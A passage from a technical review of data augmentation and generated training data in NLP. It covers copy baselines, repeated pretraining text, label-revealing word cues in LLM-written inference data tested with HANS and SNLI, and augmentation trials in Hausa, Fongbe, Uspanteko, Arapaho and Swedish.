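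The study has no baseline trained on copies of the original texts. Paraphrasing and word insertion could supply the same number of variants, so different amounts of data are unlikely to explain the differences between the two methods' results. The comparison with unaugmented data is less fair because each classifier trained for a fixed number of epochs, so one with 15 variants per text took about 16 times as many training steps as one with only the originals.

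The gains over unaugmented data were largest with QLoRA, which uses less memory than ordinary training and adjusts only a small set of added weights. With ordinary training, augmentation sometimes lowered accuracy. The unaugmented QLoRA models may have trained for too few steps, which would explain this pattern, but only a baseline trained on copies of the original data could confirm it.

In the same study, about 80% of back-translation's outputs were duplicates. After removing them, Cegin and colleagues had only two or three distinct variants of many texts, compared with up to 15 from other methods. Back-translation's weaker results may therefore come partly from shorter training. Keeping the duplicates, or repeating the remaining variants, would have equalised the number of training steps.

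Comparing generated data with the same amount of real data avoids this problem. For *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) had language models write 100 examples per class in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili. Compared with classifiers trained on 100 real examples per class, those trained on the best kind of generated data scored 5 points lower on recognising user requests, 10 points lower on identifying topics, and 7 points lower on sentiment. The prompts contained up to ten real examples per class. The study did not include a control that repeated those ten examples ten times, which would have shown how much the generated text added.

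### Repeated text in pretraining

Developers of large language models face a related question when they run short of new text for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word. Repeating a large dataset once seems to lower performance only slightly compared with using new text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model trained twice on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) performed almost as well as one trained once on 400 billion different tokens. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports 45.5% accuracy after two passes through 10 billion tokens and 46.2% after one pass through 20 billion.

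Repeating the training data too many times can make a model worse. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens of English web text. They measured its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. With plain repetition, loss reached its lowest value, 4.015, after 16 epochs (passes through the data) and then rose as the model memorised the training text.

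The team then altered the text in several ways and trained for at least 100 epochs. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the best loss to 3.841, after 28 epochs. The best combination, which reached 3.805 after 68 epochs, involved replacing 5% of the tokens, reversing half of the texts and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead. A loss of 3.805 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, instead of 55.

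The comparison is a strong control for repeated data because its baseline was plain repetition. The team compared each method at its own best epoch, so a shortage of training steps cannot explain the gain. Not every alteration helped. Training the model to predict a token one to five places ahead, with each distance equally likely, gave a best loss of 4.016, the same as plain repetition.

Several differences could explain why alterations helped here but did little for BERT. BERT had already learned from a large amount of text before it saw the 10 or 20 examples, whereas this model started untrained and saw the same text many times. The program also made new random changes on every pass instead of storing a fixed set of variants, and the model always had to predict the original tokens. Neither experiment shows which difference matters most.

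The loss was measured on unaltered text, so the improvement cannot come from a test set that resembles the altered training data. The gain in other abilities was less certain. Average accuracy on five standard tests rose from 41.0% to between 41.2% and 43.3%, but the team considers these scores too noisy at this scale to rank the methods. They did not test whether random replacement changed how much the model relied on spurious correlations.

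## Word cues in inference data written by language models

Teams now use language models for much of the rewriting they once did with synonym lists, and can also use them to write new training examples from scratch. Model-written text can contain strong cues to the labels. In a 2025 experiment with English inference data, classifiers given only the hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of model-written examples correctly, because certain words nearly always came with one label. It is less clear that such cues harm a model that is also given the premises. In a second 2025 experiment, generated examples slightly strengthened the link between lexical overlap and entailment, but training on them did not consistently make models rely more on overlap. Both experiments used newly written examples, so they are only indirect evidence about paraphrases.

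### Paraphrases and new examples

*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* uses language models both to paraphrase sentences and to write new examples, but includes the label only in the prompt for new examples. The paraphrasing prompt contains the original sentence and an instruction to reword it with the same meaning and emotional tone. The prompt for new examples contains the name of a category, a few sentences from it, and an instruction to write another sentence of the same kind.

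A language model that writes new examples is given the label first, so it can word contradictions one way and entailments another. A model that only paraphrases existing examples has no direct way to vary its wording by label, so its typical wording becomes a cue to the label mainly when a team paraphrases one label's examples more than another's.

A paraphrase also keeps the content that a person chose. If crowd workers contradicted various premises with sentences about sleep, traffic and breakfast, the paraphrases will cover the same topics. A language model that writes its own contradictions may repeat the same idea thousands of times.

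### A test in which overlap misleads

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, an English test set for finding out whether inference models rely on lexical overlap. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" both contain every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but only the first entails it.

HANS has 30,000 such pairs, and half of them are entailments. Some of the non-entailments test narrower versions of the same shortcut. In "The doctor near the actor danced", the hypothesis "The actor danced" consists of consecutive words from the premise. In "If the artist slept, the actor ran", the hypothesis "The artist slept" is a complete clause from the premise. The team filled in sentence templates with nouns and verbs that make sense in either order. This rules out pairs such as "The student read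 the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could label correctly because the hypothesis is absurd.

BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, labelled nearly every HANS pair an entailment. On the pairs that were not entailments, accuracy was below 10% in most cases. BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and" and the hypothesis had one acting on the other, but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

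MultiNLI contains few training pairs in which word overlap is a misleading cue for entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise and the premise entailed the hypothesis, but only 261 with the same overlap and no entailment. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could classify those 133 pairs correctly by learning a second cue about negation, while still relying on overlap elsewhere.

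Smaller inference models still fail in the same way. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned baseline models labelled 94.7% of HANS examples as entailments, although only 50% are.

### Generated pairs and lexical overlap

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) used HANS to test the effect of generated training data. They expected generated text to be less varied than human text, and therefore to make a model rely more on word overlap even as its ordinary test score rose.

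The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on MultiNLI and used it to generate the data. Each prompt stated a label, and the model continued with a premise and a hypothesis. It produced more than 1.8 million pairs. The team discarded only the outputs from which a program could not extract both sentences.

The classifier, another copy of Llama-2-7B, was trained in two steps. First, six versions were trained on different amounts of MultiNLI, from no examples to 391,722. Each version was then trained further on up to 73,080 more pairs, either from MultiNLI or from the generator, with sets of the same size from each source. For the version already trained on all of MultiNLI, the extra MultiNLI pairs were repeats and served as a copy baseline.

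The table shows how many pairs had full overlap, meaning that every word of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise.

| Label | MultiNLI | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,139 of 130,541 (1.64%) | 24,360 of 631,992 (3.85%) |
| Neutral | 69 of 130,573 (0.05%) | 690 of 562,822 (0.12%) |
| Contradiction | 172 of 130,608 (0.13%) | 1,504 of 624,999 (0.24%) |

Full overlap was about twice as common in the generated data as in MultiNLI under every label. Its link with entailment was only slightly stronger: entailments made up 91.7% of the full-overlap pairs in the generated data, compared with 89.9% in MultiNLI.

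A random set of 73,080 generated pairs with equal numbers of each label would contain about 940 pairs that support the shortcut and 90 that contradict it. The same number of MultiNLI pairs would contain about 400 that support it and 45 that contradict it. Training on generated data therefore gives a classifier more examples where the shortcut works, but also more where it fails.

Zhang and Pavlick report their test scores only as curves. On MultiNLI, generated data improved the model versions that had seen few examples in the first stage of training. With a large enough generated set, these versions improved as much as they did with more MultiNLI data. Versions that were already well trained gained little from either kind of data.

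Only one of the six versions, the one that started with 20,000 examples, clearly showed the expected pattern on HANS. Its MultiNLI score rose while its HANS score fell. The version trained on all of MultiNLI also lost a fair amount on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of generated data, and Zhang and Pavlick consider that result inconclusive. In most conditions, MultiNLI data raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than generated data did. They conclude that the gap exists but is less serious than they had expected.

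They also built a deliberately biased set, in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on it drove accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads. Generated data can therefore cause this damage if the bias is strong enough, and HANS can detect it. But only 3.9% of the entailments in the ordinary generated set had full overlap, compared with all of them in the biased set, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the link between overlap and entailment must be before harm becomes clear.

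The design may also have kept the harm small. The generator had trained on the full MultiNLI training set, so it had learned how often people write each kind of pair. A team with only 5,000 labelled examples could not train such a generator. Zhang and Pavlick also trained on the generated data in a separate second step. Most augmentation mixes generated data with the original data, which they mention as a variation worth testing.

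### Hypotheses that give away the label

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, looked for cues in the hypotheses alone. They started from SNLI, a human-written inference dataset whose premises are photo captions. Crowd workers had written three hypotheses for each caption, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, each wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions under nearly the same instructions, producing 133,629 training pairs per model. For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", a crowd worker had written the contradiction "There are two women in the living room", and GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool".

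The generated hypotheses were not rewordings of SNLI's. They shared few words with the human-written hypotheses for the same caption and label, and a manual review of thousands of examples found that their content differed too.

The team then trained two kinds of hypothesis-only model to predict the labels, using BERT and naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines the evidence from single words. BERT scored between 86% and 96% when trained and tested on separate hypotheses written by the same language model. On human-written SNLI, it scored 72%, still far above the 33% expected from guessing.

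The cues also carried over from people to GPT-4. The table gives the accuracy of hypothesis-only models trained on human-written SNLI.

| Model | Tested on SNLI | Tested on GPT-4's data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Both models did much better on GPT-4's text than on the kind of text they were trained on. GPT-4's text seems to contain many of the same word cues as crowd workers' text, but more regularly. Transfer from generated hypotheses to SNLI was weaker, and models trained on generated hypotheses did worse on SNLI than on text by other language models.

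Cleaner labels cannot explain a gain of 16 to 18 points. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Agreement was lower for Llama 2 (89.7%) and Mistral (83.7%). They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, after agreeing with 77.0% of its labels.

The result matters for testing as well as training, because a model trained on SNLI could score 88% on a test set of GPT-4's pairs without using the premises.

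### Measuring a give-away word

To find the words responsible, Proebsting and Poliak calculated how often each word came with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

The word "swimming" appears 16,281 times in the training hypotheses written by GPT-4, and about 15,000 of these uses are in contradictions, a share of 0.92. With three equally common labels, a word unrelated to the label would have a share near 0.33 for each. The team called a word a give-away if its share for one label was at least 0.8.

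A word with a high value has little effect if it is rare, so they ranked the give-away words by frequency. The table shows the most frequent one for each label, with its value and number of occurrences.

| Written by | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | Humans (0.95; 128) | tall (0.85; 418) | sleeping (0.84; 1,747) |
| GPT-4 | person (0.85; 11,764) | to (0.85; 7,087) | swimming (0.92; 16,281) |
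| Llama 2 | person (0.81; 22,264) | Someone (1.00; 4,092) | celebrity (0.92; 2,359) |
| Mistral | There (0.99; 16,707) | be (0.97; 5,154) | The (0.81; 38,491) |

The values for human and generated text are similar, but the word frequencies are very different. "Sleeping" occurs in about 3% of SNLI's contradictions, whereas "swimming" occurs in about a third of GPT-4's. In Mistral's data, the first word is often enough to predict the label. About 70% of its contradictions begin with "The", as in "The women are shopping for clothes", and more than a third of its entailments begin with "There".

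Some cues are easy to explain. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applied the same formula to pairs of adjacent words and found that "nobody is" and "nobody has" appeared only in examples labeled as contradictions. It suggests that annotators negate the premise because this is the easiest way to contradict it. The words "sleeping" and "swimming" are similar cues, since a person hiking in a photograph cannot be doing either.

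Other cues probably came from the prompt. It included an example of a neutral hypothesis containing the words "someone" and "catch", and both became cues for the "neutral" label in Llama 2's data. A single example in a prompt can therefore introduce a cue into thousands of training examples.

The prompting method may also have encouraged repetition. SNLI's crowd workers were advised not to reuse the same sentence. The language models could not follow such advice because they answered each prompt without a record of their earlier answers. "Swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the training data GPT-4 generated. Listing recent answers in the prompt or assigning a different topic each time might have reduced repetition, but the study tested only one prompt.

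When predicting labels from only the ten most informative words, naive Bayes scored above 60% on each of the three generated datasets. On SNLI, ten words barely improved on the one-third baseline.

### From a cue to a shortcut

A full inference model, unlike a hypothesis-only model, sees the premise and might use it properly. Showing a shortcut would require training a full model on GPT-4's pairs and testing it on a case such as the premise "Two girls are swimming in a lake" with the hypothesis "Two girls are swimming". A model that relied on the word "swimming" would label this entailment a contradiction.

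Proebsting and Poliak did not train full models, and they write that the harm to such models is unclear. They cite earlier research in which models that could have ignored the premise still used it. GPT-4's data also contains about 1,300 occurrences of "swimming" in examples that are not contradictions, so using the premise could help a model label examples with that word. The study therefore demonstrates strong spurious correlations, but it is an inference that full models would learn them as a shortcut.

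The hypothesis-only test can also miss cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) constructed an extreme case by making three copies of each SNLI example, each with a different label, and replacing the premise in each copy with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on this dataset, but a model that also sees the premise can get every answer right by reading the label there. The test also misses lexical overlap, a more realistic cue, because detecting it requires comparing the two sentences.

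The two 2025 studies measured different cues. Proebsting and Poliak trained hypothesis-only models to detect word cues, while Zhang and Pavlick counted full overlap. Zhang and Pavlick also fine-tuned their generator, Llama-2-7B, on MultiNLI, which taught it to imitate the mix of sentences in a large human dataset, whereas the other study's models had only instructions and a few examples. This may be why the overlap cue strengthened only slightly while word cues became much stronger, but nobody has tested both kinds of generator on both kinds of cue.

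### Generated examples and harder tests

Experiments with more recent models give some evidence of how generated pairs affect a full inference model. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs. They then replaced up to 500 pairs per label with pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written before fine-tuning. They kept a generated pair only if the model gave it the same label eight times in a row.

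The table shows percentage accuracy on SNLI and other inference datasets. The harder datasets are those where the model fine-tuned only on SNLI scored below 70%.

| Training data | SNLI | Easier datasets | Harder datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 85.0 | 83.0 | 64.8 |
| SNLI only | 92.5 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| SNLI with short, simple generated pairs | 92.5 | 83.3 | 58.8 |
| SNLI with longer, more complex generated pairs | 92.3 | 82.2 | 60.9 |

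Fine-tuning on human-written SNLI raised the SNLI score by more than seven points and lowered the other two scores. This is consistent with the model having learned cues specific to SNLI, but it could also have adapted to SNLI's short captions in other ways.

Simple generated pairs recovered the loss on the easier datasets but not on the harder ones. The average for the harder datasets also obscures large differences between them. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0% on entailments that the text implies but does not state, while it rose from 60.6% to 64.1% on another of the harder datasets. The SNLI score did not reflect any of these differences.

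Stacey and colleagues attribute the weak results on harder datasets to the simplicity of the generated pairs. They rated 50 examples of each kind for difficulty on a ten-point scale. The simple generated pairs averaged 3.4, SNLI's pairs 3.8, and the more complex generated pairs 4.5. The more complex pairs improved GPT-4o-mini's score on the harder datasets and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 65.9% to 68.7%, but they lowered Command R's from 59.5% to 58.2%.

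Word cues could produce a similar pattern, but the team did not count words that give away the label or test on HANS. They averaged five training runs because scores on outside datasets vary a lot from run to run. Zhang and Pavlick report no repeated runs, so their irregular HANS curves are harder to interpret.

Results from older classifiers may not hold for current models. In the same study, the three commercial models scored between 59.5% and 65.9% on the harder datasets after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI pairs. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two older types of model, scored between 42.0% and 48.4% after training on all of SNLI, which has more than 50 times as many pairs.

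Examples that are easy to learn do not necessarily contain a shortcut. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) found that most sets of generated sentiment and emotion examples were easier for a classifier to learn than human-written ones. A strong cue would make examples easier, but so would plain wording or a lack of borderline cases, and the study did not separate these causes.

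### What is known about paraphrases

Training a model on paraphrases has detectable effects. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, tried to identify classifiers whose training data included text written by language models. They generated this text with two kinds of prompt, one of which asked for paraphrases of real texts. They checked how confidently each classifier labelled 200 texts, and from this could tell with an average accuracy of 87% whether it had been trained on such data.

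Classifiers trained on generated text tended to be more confident about generated text. This shows that they had adapted to its style, but not that they used the style to choose a label. They could have adapted even if every label had the same share of paraphrases.

Paraphrasing inference data would probably preserve many of the cues that people left in it. "Nobody is in a pool" might become "There is no one in the pool", which is still a negation and a contradiction. Paraphrasing the premise and the hypothesis separately could also reduce their overlap and blur contrasts in meaning, as back-translation can.

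Proebsting and Poliak's method could test whether paraphrasing adds word cues. Researchers would have GPT-4 paraphrase SNLI's human-written hypotheses without seeing the labels, then train BERT to predict the labels from the paraphrases alone. A score near SNLI's 72% would mean that paraphrasing added few word cues, while a score near 90% would mean that paraphrases share the problem found in newly written examples.

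## Augmentation trials in Hausa, Fongbe, Uspanteko and Arapaho

Most of the augmentation experiments described so far used English, and researchers have run far fewer trials in low-resource languages. The effects in those trials were mostly small and uneven, with a few clear losses. Wrong labels and unnatural text could explain the losses. None of the researchers tested whether their models had learned a shortcut.

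### Two tagging tasks in West Africa

In *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tried two kinds of augmentation in Hausa and Fongbe. Hausa has about 58 million speakers and a fair amount of text online. Fongbe has about 2.3 million speakers, and its spelling marks tone with accents. The syllable "kɔ" means "harvest", "build" or "neck" depending on its tone. Earlier evaluations had found that language models handle Hausa much better than Fongbe, so the team expected augmentation to help more in Hausa.

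Both tasks involve labelling words. In named-entity recognition, a model marks dates and the names of people, organisations and places. The team scored this task by F1, counting an entity as correct only if the model found its exact boundaries and type. In part-of-speech tagging, the model assigns each word to one of 17 categories, such as noun or verb, and the score is the percentage of words it labels correctly.

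For the first method, the team gave five labelled training sentences to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and asked it to write five more. For the second, they back-translated training sentences through English with NLLB-200, Meta's No Language Left Behind system. The tagger was AfroXLMR, a multilingual model adapted to African languages. They froze its weights and trained only a final layer that assigns the labels.

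| Language and task | Original sentences | Score without augmentation | Generated sentences added | Change in score | Back-translations added | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, entities | 5,716 | 85.05 | 2 | −0.24 | 2 | −0.07 |
| Fongbe, entities | 4,343 | 84.17 | 492 | −1.81 | 500 | +0.01 |
| Hausa, parts of speech | 753 | 91.86 | 490 | −0.05 | 500 | +0.17 |
| Fongbe, parts of speech | 810 | 85.42 | 499 | +0.33 | 500 | −0.35 |

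The Hausa entity results are barely a test of augmentation, because each augmented training set contained only two extra sentences. Adjovi and colleagues explain that Gemini failed to produce usable Hausa examples, but not why back-translation also added only two sentences. The results still give a rough measure of chance variation. The score moved by 0.24 points when the training data hardly changed, so changes of 0.17 or 0.35 points elsewhere mean little.

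The team ran each condition with only two random seeds. Back-translation lowered Fongbe part-of-speech accuracy by 0.35 points, but the standard deviation between the two runs was 0.43. The 0.33-point gain from generated sentences looks more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, though two runs are too few to confirm it. Only the 1.81-point loss on Fongbe entities is large enough to be clear from two runs.

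Adjovi and colleagues prompted Gemini separately for each of the two Fongbe tasks, with different examples and labels, although they write that the same generated data hurt one task and helped the other. Generated sentences made up 10% of the augmented entity data and 38% of the part-of-speech data. The opposite results may therefore reflect differences between the two datasets as well as between the tasks.

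Freezing AfroXLMR probably limited how much augmentation could help or harm performance. The final layer could learn from the new sentences, but the model's underlying representations of Fongbe stayed fixed.

### Errors in the generated Fongbe

To find out why the generated sentences had hurt entity recognition, the team inspected 50 of them, along with 50 that Gemini had written for part-of-speech tagging. Entity labels follow a strict scheme in which the first word of a name gets the label "beginning", any further words of the name get "inside", and all other words get "outside". In "Ama Mensah sings", the correct labels are "beginning", "inside" and "outside".

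About 30% of the entity sentences broke this scheme, for instance by labelling a word as the inside of a place name that had no beginning. About 60% had missing or misplaced tone marks on names, and about 25% contained names that did not follow Fongbe conventions. Tone errors also appeared in 55% of the part-of-speech sentences, but an annotator familiar with Fongbe found more than 80% of the tags plausible, since a noun with the wrong tone mark is usually still recognisable as a noun.

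Wrong labels are therefore a likely cause of the loss on entities, though perhaps not the only one. If 30% of the 492 generated sentences had broken label sequences, they would number about 150, or 3% of the training set. A program could have removed them, and retraining on the rest would have shown how much of the loss they caused. The team discarded output that it could not parse but did not otherwise filter for quality.

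A shortcut could also have contributed. The prompt required every generated sentence to contain at least one entity, and the names in these sentences often lacked tone marks. A tagger might have learned to treat a missing tone mark as a sign of a name. It would then mislabel other words as names whenever the writer of a natural text left out a tone mark. Adjovi and colleagues report only F1 for this task, which does not separate false names from missed ones.

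### Labels that land on the wrong word

Back-translation creates a different labelling problem because the new sentence has no labels. Copying the old labels onto the new sentence is called label projection. Adjovi and colleagues did this by position, giving the first word the first label, the second word the second label, and so on. The table shows the result when "On Monday Okafor visited Cotonou" comes back as "Okafor visited Cotonou on Monday".

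| Original word | Correct label | Word now in that position | Label it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | none | Okafor | none |
| Monday | date | visited | date |
| Okafor | person | Cotonou | person |
| visited | none | on | none |
| Cotonou | place | Monday | place |

The paraphrase is perfect, but four of its five labels are wrong. Adding or dropping one word near the start of a sentence can cause similar errors, because every later label shifts by one place.

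The team found projection errors in about 15% of the back-translated entity sentences and 10% of the part-of-speech sentences. At the 15% rate, about 75 of the 4,843 Fongbe entity training sentences would contain these errors, which may be too few to affect the score noticeably.

A more careful method uses a word aligner, a program that matches each word in a sentence with its counterpart in the translation. Ebing and Glavaš (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Word Alignment Details*, used one to project labels from English training sentences onto machine translations. Copying labels word by word still worked poorly, which they attribute to frequent changes in word order. They did better by labelling everything from an entity's first matched word to its last.

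Even this method can fail when the aligner matches a word wrongly or finds no match. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the example of "Royal Swedish Academy of Science", which becomes "Real Academia Sueca de Ciencias" in Spanish. The aligner mismatched "of", leaving a gap in the middle of the name that a further rule had to close.

Ebing and Glavaš also tried discarding translated sentences with incomplete matches. On 18 African languages, their strictest combination of filters raised the average entity score from 65.5 to 66.6, a gain no larger than the reported uncertainty of each score. Aligners also depend on the amount of text available in a language, so they tend to perform worst in the languages that seem to need augmentation most.

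Back-translation should be easier, because the original and the paraphrase are in the same language. *Revisiting Projection-based Data Transfer for Cross-Lingual Named Entity Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) builds on the expectation that words are easier to match within one language than across two. Searching the paraphrase for "Okafor" and "Cotonou" would have corrected the labels of both names in the example.

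### Grammatical and random changes

If unnatural text is part of the problem, a linguist might avoid it by augmenting the data according to the language's grammar. Groshan, Ginn and Palmer (2025), in *Is linguistically-motivated data augmentation worth it?*, tested this idea in Uspanteko, a Guatemalan language with fewer than 6,000 speakers, and Arapaho, which has fewer than 300 fluent speakers in the United States. The first author, a trained linguist new to both languages, spent nearly 200 hours studying them.

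The team tested translation between Uspanteko and Spanish and between Arapaho and English. They also tested glossing, in which a model labels the meaningful parts of each word. For example, an Arapaho sentence meaning "I almost ran into that skunk" begins with a single verb glossed as "PAST-almost-run.into-1S", where "1S" stands for "I".

One grammatical method added a common opening word, as in "Gee whiz I almost ran into that skunk". Its counterpart added a random word, as in "Mule deer I almost ran into that skunk". Other grammatical methods changed the aspect of Uspanteko verbs, which marks whether an action is complete, or reordered the words of Arapaho sentences, which Arapaho grammar allows.

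Each augmented model trained first on altered sentences and then on the originals, while the baseline trained on the originals in both stages. All models for a language trained for the same number of steps, so the baseline also served as a copy baseline. The table shows the change in chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely short character sequences in the output match those in the correct answer.

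| Method | 100 originals | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spanish to Uspanteko** | | | | | |
| Common opening word | +1.2 | +1.9 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Random opening word | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Changed verb aspect | +0.5 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Arapaho to English** | | | | | |
| Common opening word | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random opening word | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
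| Reordered words | −1.1 | −3.5 | −6.0 | −1.4 | −2.7 |

Most methods lowered the scores a little. Common opening words did slightly better than random ones in translation, but many of the differences are smaller than the variation between the three training runs. In Uspanteko glossing with 100 original sentences, common words raised the score by 5.8 points and random words by 5.4, from a baseline of 18.4. Knowing the grammar therefore made little difference even where augmentation helped most. Collecting more real sentences helped much more than augmentation, and 500 original sentences raised the baseline to 53.9.

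Reordering caused the clearest loss, although every reordered sentence was valid Arapaho. With 1,000 original sentences, the score for translation into English fell 6.0 points from 22.2. Speakers prefer some word orders even when the grammar allows many, so the reordered sentences may have differed too much from real ones. Groshan and colleagues conclude that added sentences must follow the grammar and also resemble the target data.

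They also checked whether the scoring had penalised correct translations for an unusual word order. When they ignored word order in translations from English into Arapaho, the average score still fell from 30.9 to 29.9. The reordered sentences had made the model worse at choosing or forming words, not only at arranging them.

It is plausible that resembling real text matters, but the team did not measure how far each set of altered sentences was from the originals. The methods also produced different numbers of variants. Adding opening words produced 20 per original sentence, while changing verb aspect produced only about 0.3. With 500 originals, the first stage of training for the verb-aspect method repeated about 150 sentences, compared with 500 for the baseline. Lack of variety could explain that method's losses, but not those from reordering, which created up to ten variants per sentence.

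The test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences. A method that reproduces a pattern in that collection, such as starting sentences with "well", can therefore raise the score without helping as much on other texts. Groshan and colleagues question whether this kind of test suits low-resource translation, because a grammatical but unusual translation may still be useful.

Unnatural text can help when the unnatural part is irrelevant to the answer. In word inflection, *Modeling the Graphotactics of Low-Resource Languages Using Sequential GANs* (2022) reports that stems from a neural generator lowered performance and random stems remained better. The paper suggests that random stems teach the model that the stem does not affect the ending. That assumption works for regular verbs like "walk" and "walked", but not for irregular ones like "run" and "ran".

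### Replacing words without a synonym dictionary

When a language has no equivalent of WordNet, researchers often use word vectors instead. These are lists of numbers that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. A word's neighbours are not always synonyms, so this method can, for example, replace the Swedish surname "Larsson" with "Eriksson".

Şahin (2021), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, compared synonym replacement based on word vectors with other methods in 12 languages, including Buryat, Kazakh, Tamil and Vietnamese. The study left out WordNet-based methods, because such resources exist only for high-resource languages, and back-translation, because it does not preserve the labels on individual words. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on, and semantic role labelling, which identifies who did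 what to whom. For semantic role labelling, Şahin simulated scarcity by using only 250 to 1,000 sentences from larger datasets.

The results for synonym replacement were irregular:

| Task | Score rose | Score fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Dependency parsing | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Semantic role labelling | 5 | 10 | 0 |

These counts include small changes that could be due to chance, but some changes were large. One Buryat part-of-speech tagger, trained on only 14 sentences, improved from 33.1% to 46.7%. One Vietnamese parser fell from 55.0 to 48.2. Şahin suggests that the replacement words did not always have the same grammatical role and that small Wikipedias produced poor word vectors. Inserting, deleting or swapping letters gave more consistent gains.

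Şahin also moved phrases within sentences, with results similar to those in Arapaho. In semantic role labelling with 250 sentences, moving phrases lowered the score from 31.3 to 26.0 in Catalan and from 35.6 to 30.8 in Czech, although Czech word order is fairly free. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

*Distributional Data Augmentation Methods for Low Resource Language* (Mahamud, Lee and Samsten, 2023) adapts EDA to Swedish by using word vectors in place of WordNet. On a sentiment dataset, this version lowered F1 at eight of ten training-set sizes. Replacing only nouns with other nouns raised F1 at seven sizes and lowered it at two, probably because it left words such as "good" and "terrible" unchanged. Even these mixed results come from a language that had much better tools than Fongbe, including its own BERT model.

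Field linguists' recordings often come with glosses, so a program can augment the data by swapping words that share a gloss. *Frustratingly Easy Data Augmentation for Low-Resource ASR* (2025) used this method, along with random replacement and generated sentences, for speech recognition in four low-resource languages. It concludes that varied sounds and sentence structures can matter more for this task than whether the sentences make sense. This is less likely to hold for sentiment analysis or entity recognition, where the label depends on the meaning.

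Newly generated text may have an advantage where translation misses cultural context. Anikina and colleagues cite a study of culturally specific commonsense reasoning in low-resource languages, which found that training on generated examples could work better than on machine-translated ones.

### Testing for shortcuts without a challenge set

These trials compared scores on ordinary test sets, which cannot show whether a model relied on a shortcut. Şahin also measured parsing accuracy separately for frequent and rare words. That shows which words the parser improved on, but not which features it used.

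The Swedish study gives a classifier the clearest opportunity to learn a shortcut. One of its datasets, DaLAJ, is used to train classifiers to judge whether a sentence is correct Swedish. Mahamud and colleagues altered only the incorrect sentences, because altering a correct one might have made its label wrong. Every odd word choice the augmentation introduced therefore appeared in a sentence labelled "incorrect". A classifier could learn to reject unusual words instead of detecting grammatical errors.

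It is unclear from the scores whether the classifier learned a shortcut. With 40% of the training data, synonym replacement raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.65, but the score without augmentation also varied between 0.55 and 0.64 as the training set grew. A direct test would be to make the same replacements in correct sentences, have a Swedish speaker remove any sentences that had become incorrect, and count how many of the rest the classifier rejected.

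Tests of this kind are harder to build for Fongbe or Arapaho. Writing a challenge set like HANS, which tests for reliance on lexical overlap, requires someone who knows the language well. The Uspanteko and Arapaho trial drew on 200 hours of study, which suggests how much effort this could take. Translating HANS could introduce errors and change the overlap it is meant to control, as happened with XNLI. A translated HANS would also be useless for entity recognition or glossing, where the likely shortcuts are different.

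Evaluation in these languages is inconsistent even without such tests. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025) reviewed 54 studies, only about half of which compared results for methods of coping with scarce data. Small effects are also hard to detect. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues, 2026) tested two inference models on samples of 50 to 500 labelled examples in 16 African languages. In some languages, scores levelled off or fell as the samples grew, and results from small samples varied widely.

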